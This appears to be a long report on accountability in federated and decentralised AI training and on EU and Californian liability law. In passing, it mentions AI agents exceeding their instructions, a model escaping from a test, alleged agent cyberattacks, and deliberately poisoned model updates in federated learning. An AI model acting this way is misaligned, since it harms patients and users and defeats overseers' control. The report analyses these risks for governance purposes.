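| C | 10 | −2 (with A), −3 (with B) | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel, so the coordinator learns only the total, 15. Real systems draw the masks at random from a range so large that a masked number reveals nothing about the update. They also need a way to remove leftover masks when a member drops out. If C's message never arrived, the other two messages would add up to 10 instead of 5.

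Suppose C has labelled its scans wrongly, so its update of 10 is a mistake. The coordinator may notice that the model has got worse, but it can't tell why. If it looks for an unusually large number among those it received, it will suspect A, whose real update was the smallest. It could identify C as the faulty hospital by repeating the round without it and getting a total of 5, but subtracting 5 from 15 would then reveal C's exact update, which was meant to stay private.

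The hospitals can't fully check the coordinator either. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) explains that systems with a single server can keep honest members' data confidential even if the server is malicious, but can't guarantee a correct result. The coordinator could announce a false total of 20, and no hospital would know. Independent organisations could run several servers together, but it is hard to find ones that can prove they aren't colluding.

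### What the remedies cost

The coordinator can limit the damage from a bad update without knowing who sent it. Each method has drawbacks, especially if C's update is correct. For example, C might be the only member that treats a rare cancer.

| Remedy | Average in the example | Cost in accuracy if C is right | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | None | None |
| Cap each update at 4 | 3 | The model learns much less from C's patients | None, but the coordinator can't check that members obey the cap if masks hide their updates |
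| Use the median, a form of robust averaging | 3 | The model ignores how far C differs from the others | Someone has to compare individual updates |
| Reject any update without a proof that it is 4 or less | 3 if C shrinks its update, 2.5 if C is excluded | The same as for the cap, or worse | Little, but members have to compute and send more |

A coordinator can also mask updates within small groups and compare the groups' totals. This narrows the search for a bad update, but a total that covers fewer hospitals reveals more about each of them.

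The cryptographic proofs in the last row let a hospital show that its update is within bounds without revealing the update. But they can create a new way to expose an honest member's data. *Armadillo* (2025) points out that in an earlier protocol, a malicious server could compromise the privacy of an honest member's data by falsely accusing that member of cheating. The server could attach evidence to each accusation, but this requires more communication. Armadillo's own protocol guarantees that the total includes every honest member whose message arrives in time, and that a dishonest member can add only a permitted value.

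An update of a permitted size can still be harmful. For example, a hospital could train its copy of the model to overlook one kind of tumour and send an update of ordinary size. No limit on size would catch this, so somebody has to test the model itself.

### A lung cancer model from twelve hospitals

Choudhury's *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* describes ARGOS, a consortium that linked 12 hospitals in eight countries to train a model that outlines lung tumours on scans. The hospitals trained the model in two groups, one of seven and one of six, with one hospital in both.

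Each hospital's own ethics board approved its data, and the hospital sent a copy of the approval to the lead partner in the Netherlands. The project told the hospitals which patients to include and how to prepare the scans.

The members validated the model on 472 patients they had set aside from the 2,078 in their data. The study was a demonstration, and it concluded that the model needed more work before doctors could rely on it.

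Several parties had some power to stop the training. The researcher in charge could end a task that had failed. Each hospital had authority over its data and its part of the software, so it could presumably withdraw. Medical Data Works, the contractor that hosted the servers, could have switched them off. But having these powers did not oblige any of them to stop training if the model turned out to be unsafe.

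Members signed an infrastructure user agreement, which let them install the software and run the algorithm. The consortium also published a template for a fuller agreement, mainly to cover privacy law and ownership of results.

In ARGOS, each hospital sent its whole model, unmasked, to a "secure aggregation server", which averaged the models without revealing the individual ones to the researcher or the other hospitals. The contractor ran this server and the central one on separate cloud machines, so the hospitals' privacy depended on the contractor keeping the two apart. The advantage is that each model could be traced to the hospital that sent it. The server checked a digital pass to confirm the sender's identity, but that check doesn't show whether the model is any good.

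Other medical networks have filled some of these gaps. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) trained models at 14 cancer centres to predict how patients with anal cancer will fare, and tested them at two others. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not quietly change the test after seeing the results. At the two outside centres, the survival model scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for a model from a single centre.

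STRONG-AYA, a network in five countries that studies young people with cancer, assigns more duties before any analysis begins. Someone independent must validate the analysis code, which will produce results only where a hospital has enough patients, for example more than ten (Stark, Lindner and colleagues, 2026, *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems*). The network has a consortium agreement, data access agreements and privacy risk assessments. The company that hosts the system has a separate service agreement and no say in the research questions or the data.

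Some networks start projects before they settle their rules. The US National Cancer Institute is paying four centres to train a model together in 2026, while its network, according to NCI's *Federated Learning*, is still writing its bylaws.

### When a member leaves

*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* recommends that members agree beforehand how to report a privacy breach, how to announce changes to the code, and which rights and duties continue after a member leaves. Agreeing on those continuing rights and duties is especially hard. *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research* warns that it may be unclear what remedy a hospital has if it withdraws after the coordinator has merged its contribution into the model.

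The coordinator can't simply subtract the departing hospital's updates, even if it has a record of them. The other members trained in later rounds on a model that already included those updates, so their own updates were influenced by them. The reliable solution is to retrain the model without that hospital. In ARGOS, where the larger group trained for 64 rounds of about 40 minutes each, this would take about 43 hours of computing plus the time to transfer the models. Retraining is affordable for a small medical model but would be very expensive for a large language model. An agreement should therefore state who pays for retraining and whether members may keep using the old model in the meantime.

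### Joint controllers under EU law

Health data networks have no standard name for whoever is responsible for each member's data. According to *Federated networks and secondary uses of health data*, the literature uses "custodian", "controller", "owner" and "steward". The choice matters in the European Union, where "controller" has a legal meaning.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree who will carry out which duties, and make the main points of the agreement available to the people whose data they use. Those people can still exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers. Under a rule similar to joint and several liability, a court can also make one controller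 pay for all the damage, unless that controller proves it was not in any way responsible. A controller that pays for all the damage can then recover the others' shares from them.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German training company was a joint controller, with Facebook, of the personal data of visitors to the company's Facebook page. Facebook tracked the visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never saw the personal data, but it had set up the page and helped define the statistics. The court added that joint controllers are not necessarily equally responsible, because responsibility depends on how far each party was involved and at which stage.

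*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned an online clothes shop whose website included Facebook's "Like" button. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

Neither case was about training AI, but together they suggest how responsibility might divide in a hospital consortium.

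| Stage | Who decides why and how | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the research question and the patients | The hospitals together | Joint controllers |
| Training on each hospital's records | The hospitals together, although each sees only its own records | Joint controllers |
| Averaging the updates | The hospitals; a contractor follows their instructions | The contractor is a processor, if the updates count as personal data |
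| Using the finished model on a hospital's own patients | That hospital | Sole controller |

A hospital can be a joint controller even if it never saw the other members' records. If the contractor used the updates to improve its own products, it would become a controller too, because it would be deciding on a purpose itself.

Whether the updates are personal data depends on what someone could learn from them. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* describes a European pilot study that cautiously treated the values its members exchanged as pseudonymised data, which the law still protects. The members signed agreements like those for a clinical trial, and all jointly controlled the project.

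These rules cover the use of personal data, not the quality of the model. If a jointly trained model misses a tumour, joint controllership does not determine which hospital should have tested it better.

### Training with strangers

Some developers train models on strangers' computers. They need computing power rather than private data, so they can train on public web text and have no reason to hide the model updates.

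*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run by March 2026, which produced a language model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone could join without approval and earn rewards through a blockchain network called Bittensor. But each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres, so few hobbyists could take part. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

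Participants uploaded their updates to storage that all the others could read. A program called a validator tested some of the updates by measuring how much each one improved the model on a small sample of text. If an update helped more with other text than with the participant's assigned text, the participant received a negative score, because it might have copied someone else's work. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9. The system also scaled the updates relative to their median size so that no single update could dominate.

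In this respect, strangers on the internet faced closer checks than the hospitals in ARGOS. The checks were possible because everyone could see the updates. But the validator could link an update only to a blockchain account, and these accounts can change hands. A participant who sent harmful updates might lose the reward, but a victim would struggle to find anyone to sue.

Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B with help from outside contributors. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that they supplied 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics chips. The system split the model into seven consecutive parts and gave each machine only one, so no contributor had the whole model.

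| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the data | The developers, who also prepared and hosted it | Pluralis, which used a public collection of educational web pages |
| Who checked contributions | The validator | Pluralis checked contributors' software before admitting them, and only its machines averaged the results |
| Who tested the result | The developers, on knowledge, reasoning and following instructions | Pluralis, by comparing its progress with a conventional training run |
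| Who could halt the run | The developers, by withdrawing the data, or whoever ran the validator | Pluralis, by closing admissions and switching off its machines |

The last row is an inference from how the systems worked. None of the tests in the table measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

### Is anyone still in charge?

Both runs still had an organiser with real control. The Covenant-72B developers slowed the planned schedule when fewer participants than expected joined, and changed a training setting when progress stalled. They then trained the model further to hold conversations. A team that can do this can also filter the data and run safety tests. A participant who supplied perhaps a twentieth of one round's computing, using text that someone else had chosen, had little influence over the model's safety.

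Pluralis had even more control. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" because it needed the company's own machines. Pluralis also ran the services that saved copies of the model's parts, so it could presumably have assembled the full model, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has it. Other large projects kept control by choosing their participants. Lidin and colleagues note that only approved participants could help train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from 2025.

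The organiser's power to halt a run is limited, however. Every Covenant-72B participant needed a complete copy of the model to train it, so if the developers had stopped, the others could have continued with their own copies, provided they found new data and a way to combine their updates. The developers have since released the model under a licence that lets anyone use it, so they can no longer withdraw it.

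Each contributor to Pluralis-8B had only one part of the model and could not have carried on alone, which makes the organiser's decision to stop more effective. But Pluralis hopes eventually to run such projects with no central coordinator and to make the parts impossible to extract from the machines that hold them. Nobody could then assemble the model for an independent safety test, and no single party could shut it down. Every request would still have to pass through all the parts in order, so the people who held copies of any one part could stop the model by all leaving, but they would first have to find one another and agree that it was dangerous.

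## Whom does the law hold responsible?

Most laws that apply to an assembled AI system assign duties to whoever fills a particular role, such as the company whose name is on the product. A court or regulator then has to work out who that is. One organisation may fill several roles, and a contributor to the system may fill none.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Treatment of free, open-source work |
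|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or starts using it under its own name | Some exemptions, but fewer for general-purpose models and high-risk systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, who develops a digital product or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Light duties for organisations that support open-source projects, and none for volunteers working outside any business |
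| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer of the product, and the manufacturer of a defective component | No liability for software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity |
| California negligence law | Anyone whose lack of reasonable care caused the harm | No special exception |

### The AI Act's providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider under the AI Act of 2024 as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. An organisation that has a system built for its own use can also be a provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

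In the hospital example, a contractor that sold the finished assistant would be its provider, and the hospital would be its deployer. If the hospital's own staff assembled the assistant, the hospital would be both.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that need an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring or sorting emergency patients by urgency. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and build in logging. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to supervise it. The deployer must also stop using the system if there is reason to think it is dangerous.

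An assistant that only fetches notes is probably not high-risk, although a doctor could do serious harm if it showed them the wrong patient's allergies. AI can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but this matters mainly for AI inside a regulated product, and a records assistant may not be part of one.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a downstream party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital began to use its assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital would become such a provider and take on all the duties that follow.

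The contractor would then no longer be the provider of that system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, would still require the contractor to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and enough access to test the system.

However, the contractor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The exception is reasonable for a contractor that never meant its product for emergency rooms, but a contractor can claim it by adding one sentence to its terms. A hospital that ignores the sentence has to meet a provider's duties without the information it needs. The hospital's best option is to read the terms first and choose another supplier if they include that sentence.

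Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the volunteers who wrote the hospital's records tool would not have to sign one. The provider itself would have to examine their code.

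The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule requires the developer of an open-weight model to have a written agreement with every high-risk provider that builds on it, including those that downloaded the model without telling anyone. A licence that set out the necessary information might count as an agreement, but permissive licences usually include no promise of help.

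The amendments added fines for breaking either rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two.

### When the duties begin

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the part of the AI Act that includes Article 25 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A hospital that changes its assistant's purpose today therefore does not yet have these duties.

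| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's full powers to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
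| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as emergency triage |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same system sold after that date. A provider therefore has a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off a redesign that would make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

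### General-purpose models and the one-third test

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give downstream providers the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source provider has to do only the last two. If a model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft or tampering, and report serious incidents, even if the model is open-source.

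The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models for narrow tasks, such as transcription or weather forecasting, don't count. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Uploading a model to a hub does not make the hub its provider.

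A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, the modification must take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A firm that can't find out the original figure substitutes a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses a systemic risk.

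Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion word fragments. For a model of a given size, computing rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so a firm fine-tuning the model would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further fragments to cross the threshold. Three passes over 8,000 medical consultations of 1,000 fragments each come to 24 million, about 200,000 times fewer. Yet training on 8,000 consultations made Seth and colleagues' clinical assistant much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

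The threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, and a regulator can measure the amount of computing used far more easily than a loss of safety. But the threshold is a poor guide to whether a modified model needs new safety tests. The original developer documents a model that the hospital isn't using, while the firm that adapted it has no duties as a model provider. That firm has duties under the Act only if it also supplies a complete AI system, and those duties are substantial only if the system is high-risk.

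CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies to enforce the Act, and expects these discussions to intensify.

One of the 2026 amendments deals with later changes more directly. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends this result, or if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The original developer is therefore responsible for a safeguard that people can easily bypass, but not for images that can be made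 only after a major alteration.

### Who is the provider of a jointly trained model?

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium develops a general-purpose model, the provider is normally either the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. Members can therefore largely settle who the provider is in their agreement. If they don't, each may assume that the coordinator has written the documentation.

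The guidelines don't cover narrow models such as the lung tumour model that 12 hospitals trained in the ARGOS project. That model was a research demonstration, and the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. If the hospitals started to treat patients with it, the Act's general definition of a provider would apply. Several of them might meet that definition by having the model developed and putting it into service under their own names. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that deciding how much control makes someone a provider when others do the development requires careful analysis. Joint controllership gives the hospitals shared duties for patients' data, but it doesn't determine which of them are providers.

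A training run among strangers is easier to classify if somebody organised it. The developers of Covenant-72B chose the data, adjusted the training and released the model, so they are probably its provider if they released it in the course of a commercial activity. The participants who lent their chips did not supply the model under their own names.

The law would be harder to apply to a training run with no organiser. The definition of a provider includes any "other body", which might be wide enough to cover an informal group, but a regulator can't easily fine a group with no address, bank account or list of members. A company that built a product on the model would be the provider of that product, but not necessarily of the model. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the model's provider if the upstream developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, but a leaderless project has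 nobody to make that exclusion.

### Third-party components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the security of the whole product, including parts that other people wrote. A manufacturer must take due care when it chooses third-party components, even free ones. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written with the maintainer.

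In the dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), this rule puts the main burden on application makers. A company that sells a coding assistant must make it secure by default. The company can't meet its duties by pointing out that the official software kit starts any program it is given. The rule supports Anthropic's view that applications must do the checking, but not Cursor's reply that the user approves each change.

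Manufacturers must also keep a list of their software's components. The list need only cover top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly, so it may leave out the software that those components depend on.

Organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. The Act defines an open-source software steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. A steward must adopt a security policy that covers how it handles flaws, cooperate with the authorities, and report certain incidents, but the authorities can't fine it.

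The Linux Foundation, or the body it created for AI projects, probably counts as the steward of the MCP software kits. The Act would not cover the text of the protocol, because it applies to products and a specification is a document. A volunteer who publishes a tool without any business behind it is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, so the people who wrote the hospital's records tool would have no duties under the Act.

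Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The internet guidelines of 1991, by contrast, let a site keep quiet about a break-in. The article that sets out stewards' duties applies later, from 11 December 2027.

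The Act leaves out organisations that assemble software for their own use. A hospital that builds an assistant by connecting a free model to a free tool is not a manufacturer, because it markets nothing, although other laws require it to protect its patients' data. If the hospital bought the assistant instead, the seller would have to vouch for every component.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

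The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act rely on regulators and fines. The new Product Liability Directive entitles injured people to compensation without proof that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

Suppose a contractor sells the hospital an AI assistant, and the assistant shows a doctor the wrong file. The doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to, and the patient suffers €300,000 of harm.

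| Party | Could the patient claim from it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Contractor | Yes, if the assistant was defective, even if the fault was in a part that someone else wrote |
| Firm that adapted the model | Yes, if its model was defective and made the assistant defective |
| Volunteers | No, if they work outside a commercial activity |
| Hospital | Not as a mere user, though the patient might have a negligence claim under national law |

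If both the contractor and the adapting firm are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the patient can recover the full €300,000 from either. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. If the adapting firm is bankrupt, the contractor bears the whole loss. A very small software company can have the contractor agree in advance not to seek a contribution from it, but the patient can still sue the company.

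The contractor is also responsible for the volunteers' tool. It is sensible for the contractor to bear the loss, because it chose the tool, profits from the product and can buy insurance. It could reduce its risk by paying the volunteers to fix the tool.

The directive also helps patients who can't tell which component failed. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient shows that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. The court also has to consider how a product may change as it learns. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this requirement as evidence that unpredictable behaviour can be a foreseeable risk.

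The original hospital incident would fall outside these rules because nobody was injured. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a breach of privacy alone. The patient whose file the doctor saw would have to rely on data protection law, under which the hospital is the controller of its records and the obvious party to sue.

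A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. The Commission's 2022 draft would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each member state's law, and a patient may have to prove much more in one country than in another.

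### "The AI did it" is not a defence in California

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mainly on ordinary state law. In a negligence claim, they have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Any party in the supply chain can be a defendant.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another person or company was at fault.

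Authorities elsewhere had already rejected similar arguments. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to its chatbot's false statements, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for them. After a scoring system wrongly marked people from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority pointed out in its defence that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority dismissed this defence, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recounts.

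California also limits joint and several liability. Under a rule that voters approved in 1986, each negligent defendant can be liable for all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of non-economic losses, such as distress. A patient whose private file reached a stranger would probably suffer mostly distress, and would have to collect each party's share of the damages for it separately. If one party had no money, its share would go unpaid.

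Product liability claims are less predictable, because American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google over her teenager's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the product claims against the chatbot company could proceed, and that the mother could also pursue Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was liable.

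Component makers have a strong defence in many states. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, they are liable if the component itself was defective, or if they took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. A company that publishes a sound general model and never hears from the hospital would be hard to hold liable. A customer's contract with a supplier may also limit what the customer can recover.

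### What People v. OpenAI Foundation tests

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about its safety work. The suit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including an incident at Hugging Face in July.

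The case tests whether a developer can be liable for what its models do before it releases them. Much of the European law above applies only once a company puts a product on the market or into use. A model that escapes from a test has no deployer who could share the blame, and its victims never agreed to any terms of service. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain models during testing. A decision based on the company's public statements would be narrower, since a developer could avoid liability by promising less.

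The case may do little to clarify how courts should divide responsibility among several companies, because the alleged failures are OpenAI's own. Blycha and colleagues also mention *Mobley v. Workday*, which is more directly relevant to supply chains. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue the claim that Workday, which supplied software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. On that theory, a supplier that does part of its customer's work can be liable for how it does that work.

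### Should the user still carry most of the duty?

Many regulators focus on the organisation that uses an AI system, such as a bank or a social media platform. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026), the legal scholar Chris Reed and five student researchers argue that this approach assumes the organisation knows the risks of its activity and can control them. With AI agents, which choose their own way of reaching a goal, suppliers have much of that knowledge and control.

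A bank may never learn how its supplier's model tends to fail, because the supplier keeps the information confidential or does not know of the risk. Suppliers may also each make a reasonable choice that is dangerous only when combined with the others' choices. Reed and colleagues conclude that the user is then liable for a failure for which nobody is fully morally responsible.

They also identify a perverse incentive for organisations to monitor their AI less, because an organisation that monitors little can plausibly claim that it did not know about its own failures. Close monitoring collects evidence of those failures, and monitoring required by one regulator can produce evidence for another.

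A critic could reply that the user did control the decision to deploy a system it did not understand. Data protection authorities have taken roughly this view. Blycha and colleagues add that the law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. So many agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that a deployer ought to expect similar behaviour. The hospital only has to realise that a tool with access to every patient's file might open the wrong one, even if it cannot predict which.

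This reply is strong when the user can limit the damage with its own controls, as the hospital could by restricting the assistant to one ward. It is weaker when the fault is hidden in the model and a competent user could not have found it.

Reed and the students want the user to keep primary responsibility, because it governs the service in which the AI acts. They would also add duties for suppliers like Microsoft, although Microsoft funded the research.

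There are practical reasons to hold one party primarily responsible. A patient knows which hospital she went to, but not who maintains its records tool. If several companies each had a partial duty to her, she might spend years finding out which one had failed. A primary party also has a reason to demand information from its suppliers. British financial rules, for instance, require firms to secure cooperation and access from the companies they outsource work to, and cloud providers responded by offering financial customers special terms. A hospital or a small bank has much less bargaining power, so it may need a law that gives it the same information.

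The approach works best when the primary party can pay, refuse a bad component and pass some of the cost upstream. The contractor in the allergy example could do all three. A small clinic that assembled its own assistant from free parts could at most refuse a component.

### Where nobody may answer

In the clinic's case, the clinic itself is usually responsible under the law. It is the controller of its patients' data, and it might also be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which includes people who develop a product for their own use. But the volunteers are exempt, and the model's developer may have done nothing wrong. The clinic may lack the skill to prevent another accident and the money to compensate an injured patient, whose claim would then be worth little.

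In other cases, the law may assign a duty to neither of two parties. For example, nobody has to document or test a general-purpose model after modest fine-tuning, unless it goes into a high-risk system. The law can also cover one stage of a service but not another. When the British regulator Ofcom investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X, it could examine whether X had protected users from seeing them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Ofcom's powers did not cover how the separate Grok service created the images.

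Liability is harder to assign when agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a hospital's booking agent and an insurer's payment agent exchange messages and together cancel an urgent operation. Each follows its instructions, and neither is defective by itself. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, but no one manufactured the combination, which existed only while the two agents were exchanging messages. The patient could still sue both organisations for negligence, but would have to prove that at least one of them should have foreseen this kind of failure.

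Technical records might not settle who is responsible. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap", in which protocols such as MCP can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly authorised it to act. They are promoting a legal registry they designed, so they have an interest in describing the gap as wide. Courts can already infer authority from contracts and conduct, though slowly. Even if the hospital's log showed that the insurer's agent had a valid pass to change the booking, the two organisations could spend years disputing whether anyone had authorised it to cancel an operation.

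## What would make responsibility enforceable across organisations?

Enforcement requires proof that an agent had permission to act, but also a way to find out which component failed and who authorised the action. Someone must have the power to stop or withdraw the component, and the responsible party must face consequences for neglect. Browser makers, with the help of public logs, can do all of this when a certificate authority is careless.

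The hospital whose assistant displayed the wrong patient's file is in a much weaker position. It can turn off the records tool, but it can't tell whether the tool or the model caused the error. The volunteers who wrote the tool would lose little by ignoring the hospital's complaint.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone who downloads a model or software package check that nobody has altered it since a particular person or company signed it. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The user's software computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the signed one.

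Sigstore is a free signing service that lets developers sign files without having to guard a key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account, gets a short-lived key, and signs the file. A public log records the signature, and anyone can check a model against that log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (June 2025) announced OpenSSF Model Signing, a common signature format for AI models. NVIDIA uses it for every model it hosts in its own catalogue. Fine-tuning changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches and whoever altered the model has to sign it again. The new signature identifies that person or company but doesn't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

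A valid signature can also come from an attacker. In 2024 an engineer found a back door in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems include. The attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of xz's overworked maintainer, become a maintainer too, and signed the releases that contained the back door.

Signatures remain useful after a file leaves the registry that published it. A registry can protect its own website, but Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that its protections don't automatically cover a copy on a company's internal server or one posted elsewhere. Hospitals that copy software onto isolated networks have the same problem.

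The main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, npm and PyPI, introduced signed provenance records in 2023 and 2024. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), these records identify who built a package but not which registry supplied it. An attacker can exploit this by uploading a package to a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. If the company's software fetches the public one, the attacker's signature will still be genuine. NuGet, Microsoft's registry, can add its own signature to show where a package came from, but this is optional and installation software doesn't require it by default.

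A provenance record helps only if the person installing the package knows what the record should contain. SLSA, a widely cited set of rules for these records, covers who built the software, with what instructions and from which components (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists SLSA's three ways to decide what to expect. An installer can compare each release with the first one they accepted, rely on the producer to declare the right values, or look up the values kept with the source code. The hospital could use any of these to detect an impostor, but none would have revealed that the real tool returned the nearest match.

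### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. If someone discovers a flaw in one version of the records tool, a hospital with such a list can quickly check whether it runs that version.

The two main formats for a bill of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, have covered AI models since 2023 and 2024 respectively. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes a bill of materials in the minimum evidence that a customer should demand from a model provider.

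Whoever writes a bill of materials can list only the components they know about, which may be only those from direct suppliers. The list also leaves out how the components fit together. The hospital's list would include the records tool, but not that the tool could open every file in the building.

### Who authorised the agent?

An AI assistant often uses the login of the person it works for. If a doctor asks for one patient's file and the assistant opens another, the database records that the doctor opened it. If the assistant had its own identity, the database could record both the doctor and the assistant.

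A record of delegated permission links a person to the program acting for them. For example, it might show that a particular doctor has allowed an assistant to read notes on one ward until the end of a shift. OAuth, the login standard behind MCP's authorisation rules, lets a token carry the names of both the person and the program.

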